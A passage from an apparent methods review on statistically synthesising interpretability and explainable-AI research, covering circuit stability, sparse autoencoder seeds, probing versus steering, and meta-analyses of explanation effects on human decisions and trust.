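Settings need the most care because a change that takes only one line of code may either repeat the same measurement or change the question. Rerunning a method with a new random seed or a new sample of prompts repeats the measurement, so a synthesis can average the results and treat their spread as error. Using a corrupted prompt with the names swapped, instead of one with a random name, changes the question.

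### Exact and approximate scores

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) encountered all three situations when they measured how much circuits vary. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and completing a date with a later year.

A circuit search scores every connection between two components of a model. The exact score is the change in the model's output when the researcher replaces the signal passing along that connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt. Computing it takes two model runs per connection per prompt, so scoring all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs.

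Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation of activation patching. It multiplies the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as an activation changes slightly, by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. The result is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

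In GPT-2 small, the exact score of a connection typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a connection's importance depends heavily on the prompt and is not a fixed property. The average over many prompts, however, varies much less than the scores for single prompts. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean, and one equal to the mean gives 10 per cent.

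Bias is a bigger problem for a synthesis. EAP scores were generally lower than the exact scores they approximate, and using more prompts will not close that gap. Because gradients can be calculated quickly on thousands of prompts, an inverse-variance average of exact and approximate results would give nearly all the weight to the biased approximations. It would be safer to calculate both scores for a sample of connections, estimate the gap, and correct the approximate results, adding the uncertainty of the correction to their standard errors. Méloux and colleagues could not measure the gap in the Llama models because exact scores take so much computation that they calculated them only for GPT-2 small, on two of the three tasks.

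### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

To get from scores to a circuit, the researcher averages each connection's score over the prompts and keeps the most important connections. Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole process on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts for each model and task. They compared every pair of resulting circuits, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

J = (number of connections in both A and B) / (number of connections in at least one of them)

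Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0. They did the same with newly generated sets of prompts and with paraphrased prompts. The mean overlaps were:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
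| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

An overlap of 0.561 is roughly what two circuits of 20 connections each would have if they shared 14. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 connections in GPT-2 small would almost never share any, but it is low for two circuits that are supposed to describe the same mechanism in the same model.

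Circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of prompts, compared with 30 per cent for new prompts and 15 per cent for paraphrases. These averages are not quite comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the simple subject–verb prompts, and the Llama circuits for that task were wrong about three-quarters of the time. In the five rows with all three kinds of prompts, the mean overlap is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases, and the error rates are 38, 16 and 15 per cent. In those rows, new prompts and paraphrases give similar results, and the bootstrap does much worse than either.

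Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise affects individual connections while the general mechanism survives changes in wording, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. A bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new sample of the same size, so the two should produce about the same overlap. On indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the error rate was 66 per cent with bootstrap samples and 15 per cent with new prompts, which suggests that the two sets of prompts differed in size or content. Therefore, 0.561 is a poor guide to how much two independent studies would disagree.

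Overlap also tended to be lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as lower stability in larger models, but they compared only two pre-trained models, so the difference could as easily come from the architecture or the training data. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is odd, because the reported divergence between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities is exactly zero even though their answers differ on 8 per cent of prompts.

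They tentatively propose, as a minimum, calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight cases, only that odd one would pass. The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Two circuits of 20 connections that differ by two connections each have an overlap of 0.82, while two circuits of six that differ by one each have an overlap of 0.71.

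### Settings that change the question

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the instruction-tuned Llama model. For each task, they measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of the seven. On the later-year task, the median circuit came from a version of EAP-IG that replaces activations with their average values. Replacing them with values from a corrupted prompt lowered the overlap to 0.571. Taking the median of the scores across prompts as well, rather than their sum, lowered it to 0.086. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071.

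These values come from very small circuits. The 0.071 is for circuits of six and nine connections that share one. The 0.086 is for circuits of 28 and ten connections that share three, and the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

On indirect objects, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that do not work shows that the search failed, and we can learn little about the model from it. The later-year result is more worrying, because the two configurations with overlaps below 0.1 matched the model on 80 per cent of prompts, about as often as the median circuit. Several explanations may fit this behaviour equally well, as in the small networks with thousands of valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with this but does not prove it,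 since some of the instability may come from limited samples or approximation error.

Most of these settings also change the estimand. Replacing a component's activation with its average measures a different effect from replacing it with its value on a corrupted prompt, and a few extreme prompts affect a sum much more than a median. Only the choice between gradient approximations leaves the estimand the same. If all seven configurations were treated as repeated measurements, differences in what they estimate would be mistaken for conflicting estimates of the same quantity.

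Changing the strength of the corruption also changed the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They added random noise to the input at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. They point out that weak noise shows which components respond to a small disturbance, and strong noise shows which respond to a large one. A single average across amplitudes would therefore have no clear meaning, but with enough studies, an analyst could include amplitude as a variable in a meta-regression.

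In another experiment, they varied the prompts and all the settings together and obtained 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, so every configuration excluded the same nearly 99 per cent of the network. The circuits overlapped much less in the connections they included. Four connections appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits according to the list of frequencies, although the caption of the accompanying plot gives seven.

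The Jaccard index treats all connections as equally important, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a stable core surrounded by weaker, unstable connections. They also tested only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with fairly rigid rules. The effect of one named connection under a fixed intervention is better suited to meta-analysis than the circuit, because it has a standard error and does not change abruptly when a score crosses a threshold.

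### Attribution methods and the metrics that rank them

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that 84 per cent of the data scientists they interviewed had come across attribution methods giving conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different methods would agree more. This lets developers control disagreement, but methods that agree may still be wrong.

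Some of the disagreement between explanation methods arises because they estimate different quantities. Suppose a filter gives a message a score of 1 if it contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. For a message with both words, occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time, attributes a score of 1 to each word, because removing either lowers the total to 0. Methods based on Shapley values divide the total score between the words and give each 0.5. Both answers are correct for the quantity being estimated, so averaging them to get 0.75 would not give a better estimate of either quantity.

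Nobody knows the right explanation of a real image classifier, so researchers compare attribution methods with indirect metrics. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) scored 17 methods with 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Their 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and model produced 326,790 attribution maps. The metrics measure whether a map follows the model's behaviour (faithfulness), whether it stays similar when the input changes slightly (robustness), and whether it is concise (complexity).

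The metrics often ranked the same method very differently. Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks on images varied less between metrics than random ranks would. This was true in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion and three other methods, but in a large majority for another three, including Expected Gradients. A failed test does not show that the ranks were random, because some of the tests compared only a few metrics. The disagreement hardly depended on the dataset or the model's architecture, so testing on more images would not have solved the problem.

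The metrics agreed most closely on complexity, but Klein and colleagues think the complexity metrics were wrong. All three treat each pixel separately, so they penalise a map that highlights one compact region and reward one that highlights a few scattered pixels. A meta-analysis of complexity scores could have very little heterogeneity because every study had this same bias.

Klein and colleagues take the median score for each metric, convert the results to ranks, and report the mean and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Using ranks avoids averaging scores on incompatible scales, but ranks don't measure how much better one method is than another, and adding a new method to the comparison can change them. Expected Gradients ranked best overall, but none of the earlier comparisons Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it.

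### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed

Sparse autoencoders allow a purer test of method variation because researchers can train several on the same activations and change only the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two this way on a layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, using the same text in the same order.

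A feature has one set of weights that detects it (the encoder) and another that writes it back into the activations (the decoder). Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in the first autoencoder with one in the second to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

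With nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in one were still missing from all the others. Autoencoders shared fewer features when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of features to be active at once, shared fewer than an older kind that penalises activity. Earlier work on smaller autoencoders of the older kind had found more than 90 per cent of features in common between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had also reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two.

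Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they estimated the probability of finding it again:

p = (number of other autoencoders with a similar feature) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Most features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between.

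The proportions 0.30, 0.42 and 0.75 don't all come from the same matching method, so a meta-analysis shouldn't treat them as estimates of the same quantity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder weights and let several features match the same partner. Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and decoder weights to agree. Both papers found that whether features can share a partner makes little difference, but requiring the encoder weights to agree as well might lower the proportion. The models, layers and autoencoder sizes also differ, so we can't tell from these three numbers which difference matters most.

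Unstable features, those that fail to reappear, seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and removing them still had much less effect on the model's predictions. Unstable features also responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. But they were not just noise, because as a group they covered much the same set of directions in every autoencoder. Each autoencoder divided that set into features differently, so two laboratories could find the same region of activation space and give it incompatible labels.

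A feature with a readable label may not reappear when an autoencoder is trained with a different seed. One feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one autoencoder detected abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Researchers who report such a feature should state how many other seeds produce it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs without averaging them. They removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the features most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder. This works because all the autoencoders represent the same activations. Combining features from different language models would first require a way to match one model's activations with another's.

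### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers often find a direction with a probe and then reuse it as a steering vector. But reading a concept and changing it are different estimands, and the best direction for one may not be the best for the other. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements differ by 1 along each of two axes, but the variance within each group is 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. A good probe relies almost entirely on the second axis because it is less noisy. Steering along that axis alone would leave the difference along the first axis, which is half of the total, unchanged.

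Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions that runs from one extreme to the other:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives more weight to axes with little noise, as a good probe does. When λ is large, the direction becomes the mean difference, which is the most common steering vector. The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, and compared all directions at the same level of side effects on unrelated text.

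The best direction for reading was never the best for steering. Reading worked best when λ was about equal to τ, which in this paper is the average variance within a class. At that setting, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times τ, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

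How much worse a probe direction steers is less certain. In the main experiment, the texts used for reading and for steering were slightly different. Sadeghi and Becker repeated it with matching texts, and their results table shows large changes. A value of 1 below means that the direction at λ = τ steers exactly as strongly as the mean difference:

| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matching texts |
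|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness in Gemma, leaving out an instruction and replacing a space with a line break reversed the ranking of the two directions. Most of the change came from the denominator, the effect of the mean difference, which fell from 0.56 to 0.19. In all six cases, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was, but the sizes in the table vary too much with the prompt for their average to be useful.

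Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance above chance, and the mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect. Steering lost more than probing in 11 of 12 model pairs, but the pairs come from only three models, and nine were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. If the pattern holds, a meta-analysis of probes would find less heterogeneity between models than one of steering, even for the same concepts.

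The metaphor study by Li and colleagues compares two steering methods in seven models. One adds the mean difference. The other, distributed alignment search, learns a small set of directions (16 or 32) whose replacement flips the model's answer, and then intervenes only on those. Each method tried to correct sentences that the model had wrongly labelled as literal or metaphorical:

| Model | Mean difference | Learned directions | Difference |
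|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 54% | 71% | +17 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 75% | 86% | +11 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 57% | 65% | +8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 88% | 91% | +3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 62% | 61% | −1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 72% | 61% | −11 |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 45% | −19 |

The seven differences between the two methods vary more than chance would explain, even though the methods' 95 per cent intervals overlap in every model. The widths of the intervals imply about 100 sentences per rate. If the two rates for each model are treated as independent, Q is 21.7, compared with the 6 that sampling error alone would produce on average. The pooled difference is +1 percentage point with a standard error of 4, the estimated τ (again the spread of true effects between models) is 10 points, and the 90 per cent prediction interval runs from −20 to +22. The better method seems to depend on the model, but a reader given only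 the average would conclude that the two are equally good. The mean difference did better in both models from Mistral's developer and the learned directions did better in both Llama models, so the variation may be between families.

The ranking also changes with the task and the strength of steering. When the models had to explain an adjective in their own words, the mean difference was better than the learned directions at turning literal explanations into metaphorical ones in six of the seven models. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the exception, the learned directions succeeded in 47 per cent of cases and the mean difference in 26 per cent. When the steering multiplier was doubled, the learned directions succeeded in 40 per cent and the mean difference in 57 per cent.

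Li and colleagues also steered with directions from logistic regression, a standard probe. In Llama-3.1 8B, the mean-difference direction had a larger effect on the labels in all eight comparisons. In Gemma-2 27B, the probe direction had the larger effect in six of eight. Li and colleagues did not match the two directions for side effects, which may explain part of these results. Even so, testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong recommendation for the other.

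### Running every defensible analysis

Each of these studies varies a few choices. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options at every step, runs all the combinations, and reports all the results. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* stresses that this approach assumes every combination is correct, so the list must leave out indefensible options.

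Brain imaging has the most developed examples, because turning a scan into a map of activity also takes many steps. For *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical pipelines on scans of 1,080 people and released the results for each person and for 1,000 groups of 50. Other researchers can use these to compare how much results vary between pipelines with how much they vary between samples of people.

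In a many-analysts study, independent teams make their own analysis choices. In the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study of 2020, 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team answered nine yes/no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* recounts that the answers varied between teams. Differences between participants could not explain this variation, since every team had the same data. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) argue in *One data set, many analysts* that avoidable pitfalls cause part of the variation in such studies.

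Pooling 70 analyses of one dataset requires the formula for correlated effects, because an ordinary meta-analysis would treat them as 70 independent studies and make the average look far too certain.

A multiverse analysis of a circuit could start with a specific claim, such as that a certain connection in Llama-3.2-1B belongs to the circuit for identifying indirect objects. The researcher would first fix the estimand, including the corrupted input and the method of replacing activations. Four gradient approximations, three prompt wordings and two rules for selecting connections would then give 24 pipelines. Running each one on the same 100 bootstrap samples would produce 2,400 circuits. The main results would be how often the connection appears and how much of the variation comes from the prompts and from each choice. The researcher could repeat the analysis with another type of corrupted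 input, but should report those results separately.

Two safeguards would address weaknesses in the existing circuit results. One is a minimum standard of faithfulness, set in advance, so that circuits that disagree with the model on most prompts do not count as evidence about its mechanism. The other is to calculate exact scores for every connection that any pipeline selects, plus a random sample of the rest to catch connections that all the approximations miss. For the 464 connections selected in GPT-2 small, exact scores on 1,000 prompts would take about 930,000 runs, compared with 65 million for every connection in the model.

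In a many-analysts study, the organisers would give each team the same weights, prompts and list of claims. The wording of the claims would matter because each team could answer "Is this head part of the circuit?" using its own definition of a circuit, whereas "Does replacing this head's output lower the logit difference by at least 0.5?" has one estimand. Organisers could ask both questions and measure how much less the teams disagree on the second. Teams should also submit their scores for every connection before applying any cut-off, as the imaging teams did with their activity maps. Otherwise, two teams with nearly identical scores could appear to disagree only because they chose different cut-offs.

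The organisers could also include a network with a circuit they had built in themselves, so that some questions had known answers. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports a similar exercise with simulated brain scans, in which different analysis choices still led to different results. Including a network with random weights would show how often teams find a circuit where training has not created one.

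A multiverse analysis is easier to carry out than a study with many independent analysts because one team can run it with enough computing time, but it covers only the options that the team thought of. Independent analysts may think of others. In circuit research, though, many of them would probably use the same few software libraries with the same default settings, so their agreement would partly reflect those defaults.

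## Syntheses carried out so far

Most of the statistical meta-analyses published so far concern the people who use explanations, not the internals of models. They pool experiments in which people make decisions, such as whether a hotel review is fake, with advice from an AI system. Some participants also see an explanation of the advice, which might highlight the words that influenced the system most. The explanations are meant to help people tell good advice from bad.

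These experiments are easier to combine than studies of circuits or features because many of them measure the same outcome, the percentage of decisions that people get right.

### Nine articles on explained advice

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) carried out the first of these syntheses in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They had found 393 articles in the Scopus database by February 2022. After screening these and searching through citations, they had 33 relevant articles, nine of which met all the inclusion criteria. The nine used classification tasks, reported average accuracy in enough detail to calculate an effect size, and put different people in each experimental condition, because someone who goes through several conditions may improve with practice.

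The effect size is a standardised mean difference known as Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy of the control group) / SD

SD is the standard deviation of participants' accuracy, and J is slightly below 1 because small samples tend to exaggerate the ratio. In an experiment on choosing insulin doses, people who saw similar examples were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for people who saw only the AI's advice. With a standard deviation of 5.69 points and 23 people, g is 0.964 × 8 / 5.69 = 1.36. In an experiment on judging the fat content of meals, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points, but g was only 0.50 because participants' scores varied about twice as much.

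Studies often compared several kinds of explanation with the same control group. Schemmer and colleagues divided that group among the comparisons so that no one was counted more than once. They still treated the true effects as independent, although 14 of the 33 comparisons with unaided people came from one article.

### The control group decides the result

If the control group gets no help, the measured effect includes the value of the AI's advice. Measuring what the explanation adds requires a control group that gets the same advice without the explanation.

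Two later syntheses made both comparisons with more evidence. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a workshop paper, pooled 16 studies from 14 papers. The journal version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 33 studies from 27 papers. Its search began with 786 records from three databases, but 17 of the 27 papers came from following citations. Haag included only studies that used decisions with objectively right or wrong answers, assigned different people to each condition, and showed explanations during the task. Haag excluded eight papers that reported no usable standard deviation and whose authors did not supply one.

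The table gives the pooled effects of explained advice, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Synthesis | Papers | Compared with no help | Compared with AI advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

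If both of the 2026 effects came from the same experiments, the AI's advice would account for 0.43 of the total benefit of 0.52, and the explanation for the remaining 0.09, or about a sixth. This split is only a rough guide because the experiments partly differ. The comparison with no help covers about 4,589 participants, and the comparison with advice alone covers 7,706. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, advice with an explanation would raise it by about 5 points, of which the explanation would contribute about 1.

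Five tasks in Schemmer and colleagues' data have all three conditions, so the two steps can be compared directly. These are the average accuracies:

| Task | No help | AI advice | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat content of meals | 46.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| Income above or below a threshold | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Dog breeds | 68.1% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |
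| Toxic comments | 54.4% | 52.5% | 51.8% to 52.6% |

On average, advice raised accuracy by 7.5 points and explanations added another 1.0. In the dog-breed experiment, advice with explanations had an effect of 0.83 compared with no help, but nearly all of that improvement came from the advice.

The three syntheses are not independent, because the 2026 version extends the 2024 one and both reuse some of Schemmer and colleagues' summary statistics. They also distinguish advice from explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score, such as "87 per cent certain", as an explanation, while Haag's control groups included some people who saw advice with a confidence score. The same participants could therefore be in the explanation group in one synthesis and the control group in another.

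The effects also vary widely around the small average. For explained advice compared with advice alone, Schemmer and colleagues report an I² of 57 per cent and a prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new experiment could find considerable harm or considerable benefit. Haag (2026) reports an I² of 50 per cent, and the reported figures imply a τ of about 0.2 and a prediction interval of very roughly −0.35 to 0.5.

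Even a positive average effect would not prove that explanations help people judge advice. Two of the experiments, by Bansal and colleagues and by van der Waa and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes/no task, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it in every case, people gain 4 points of accuracy from correct advice and lose 1 from wrong advice. Their accuracy rises by 3 points although their judgment has not improved. With an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, the gain is only 1 point. AI accuracy is therefore an obvious moderator, but Haag could not test it because most studies either did not report the necessary measures or differed too little.

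### Study quality and the kind of explanation

Haag rated every study with a Cochrane tool for risk of bias, which covers issues such as random assignment of participants and possible selective reporting of results. A study without a published plan could still be rated low risk if it was otherwise sound, because pre-registration is uncommon in many of these fields. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns, and four had a high risk.

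When explained advice was compared with advice alone, the pooled effects were 0.05 in studies with the lowest risk of bias, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the highest-risk group, and the differences were statistically significant. The middle result is doubtful because Haag calls it significant but prints an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. In the workshop version, the effects were 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38, so only the high-risk studies had a much larger effect. Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the 2026 average to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Weak studies may therefore explain part of the already small benefit, although Haag's tests found no sign of publication bias.

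Haag also removed five outliers from the 68 comparisons. The pooled effect barely changed, but I² fell from 50 to 15 per cent, which Haag takes as a sign that most of the variation came from a few unusual conditions. This is weak evidence, because removing the most extreme results nearly always reduces heterogeneity, and about three of 68 comparisons would exceed Haag's outlier threshold by chance.

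The synthesis covers feature attribution, counterfactuals (which show what change would have led to a different prediction) and example-based explanations (which show similar cases). Their effects compared with advice alone were:

| Explanation | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Example-based | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Feature attribution moved from last place to first as more papers were added. The differences were not significant in either version, and Haag concludes that the kind of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The data do not support a conclusion that strong, because the 2026 intervals for counterfactual and example-based explanations extend to 0.21 and 0.27, so either could be more than twice as effective as the average explanation.

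Schemmer and colleagues found a much clearer moderator, the type of data. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations had an effect of 0.72 on text tasks and 0.01 on tasks with tabular data. But seven of the eight tabular comparisons involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. People may have gained little because that task is hard, and other tabular tasks might give different results. Since the control groups had no help, the difference may also reflect better AI advice on text rather than the explanations.

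### People and AI compared with the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined whether people working with AI, with or without explanations, do better than people or AI alone. Their pre-registered search of three databases covered January 2020 to June 2023 and returned 5,126 papers. They kept only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together, which left 74 papers with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

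Combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). In one experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with AI, but the AI alone reached 73 per cent.

The synthesis uses a three-level model, robust variance estimation and the Knapp–Hartung correction, so it handles several effects from one experiment better than the earlier syntheses do. The estimate was −0.22 when effects were grouped by paper instead of experiment, and it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one paper was left out. Tests for publication bias suggested possible bias in the comparison with people alone, but not in the negative result.

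I² was 97.7 per cent for the comparison with the better partner. The largest moderator was which partner was better:

| Experiments | Effect compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| People better than AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating content | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In Cabrera and colleagues' bird-identification task, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The figure for creating content is less certain because it is based on only 34 effect sizes.

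The average of −0.23 therefore depends on which tasks and AI systems researchers had studied by mid-2023. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks. If the pattern holds, the average for the same tasks would then become more negative, even if people used the advice as well as before.

As in probing and patching, the effect size depends partly on the design of the experiment. Some experiments tested people on 15 images and others on as many as 500. For someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 12 points on a 15-question test and 2 points on a 500-question test. If people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, a 3-point gain in accuracy gives a g of 0.23 on the short test and 0.55 on the long one. Differences in test length may therefore explain some of the heterogeneity.

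Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. This advice goes further than the result supports, because the analysis compares different experiments. Haag's comparisons with advice alone are better evidence because they are made within experiments, though they also suggest a small effect.

An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies, comparing experiments that told participants afterwards whether their decisions were right with experiments that didn't. Explanations were associated with better results than either the human or the AI achieved alone when participants received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This is plausible, because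 people need to see the AI's mistakes to learn which explanations to distrust. But this comparison between experiments was chosen after the original result was known, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

### Explanations and trust

People may trust an explanation that does not help them. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that example-based explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes better than rules did, but that people preferred and trusted the rules more.

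Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled correlations between explainability and trust. They searched Scopus, IEEE and Web of Science for articles from 2017 to 2024 and found 1,305 records. They excluded studies that did not report the necessary statistics, which left 90. The width of one published interval implies about 35,000 participants in total.

The random-effects estimate of the correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. I² was 78 per cent and τ² was 0.009, which implies a 95 per cent prediction interval from about 0.01 to 0.37. The association is probably positive in most settings but could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. The studies used explanations ranging from interactive dashboards to written accounts, but Atf and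 Lewis did not test whether such differences explain the variation between studies.

Atf and Lewis's paper contains several inconsistencies. It reports two nearly equal random-effects results, 0.196 and 0.194, but gives a test statistic of 17.13 for the first and 7.68 for the second. The 7.68 is also too low for the interval printed beside it. The paper counts 30 studies that measured trust with interviews, observation and other qualitative methods, although its selection rules excluded qualitative studies without suitable statistics. Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias only by judging a plot by eye.

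Even a flawless meta-analysis of these correlations could not support the conclusion that explainability increases trust, because people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly. More trust is also not always better, since explanations sometimes lead people to follow bad advice.

### Counting positive papers on syntax

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed research on how language models handle syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. They searched Google Scholar, followed citations from six earlier reviews, and narrowed 636 candidates to 337 articles available by July 2025. They recorded 32 variables for these articles, including the model, language, method and type of syntax, and collected 3,074 results in a public database.

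The studies concentrate on a narrow range of models and languages. BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the results, or 58 per cent with its variants included. Sixty-nine per cent of the articles tested only English. The methods fall into three groups: behavioural tests of model outputs, probing, and mechanistic studies, which include more than 80 specific techniques. Across the field, only 19 per cent of studies used interventions.

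Studies of behaviour had enough in common for a quantitative synthesis. One benchmark, BLiMP, contains pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The average score was 72 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Models did best on agreement between words and worse where syntax depends on meaning.

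Graichen and colleagues also fitted a regression to 1,557 other accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages, with separate terms for the study and the model. Accuracy rose by about 6.5 percentage points for each step up a scale of a language's digital resources. The analysis is close to a multilevel meta-analysis, but it covers only the models' outputs. Coverage is also uneven, with one study supplying 77 per cent of the scores for agreement.

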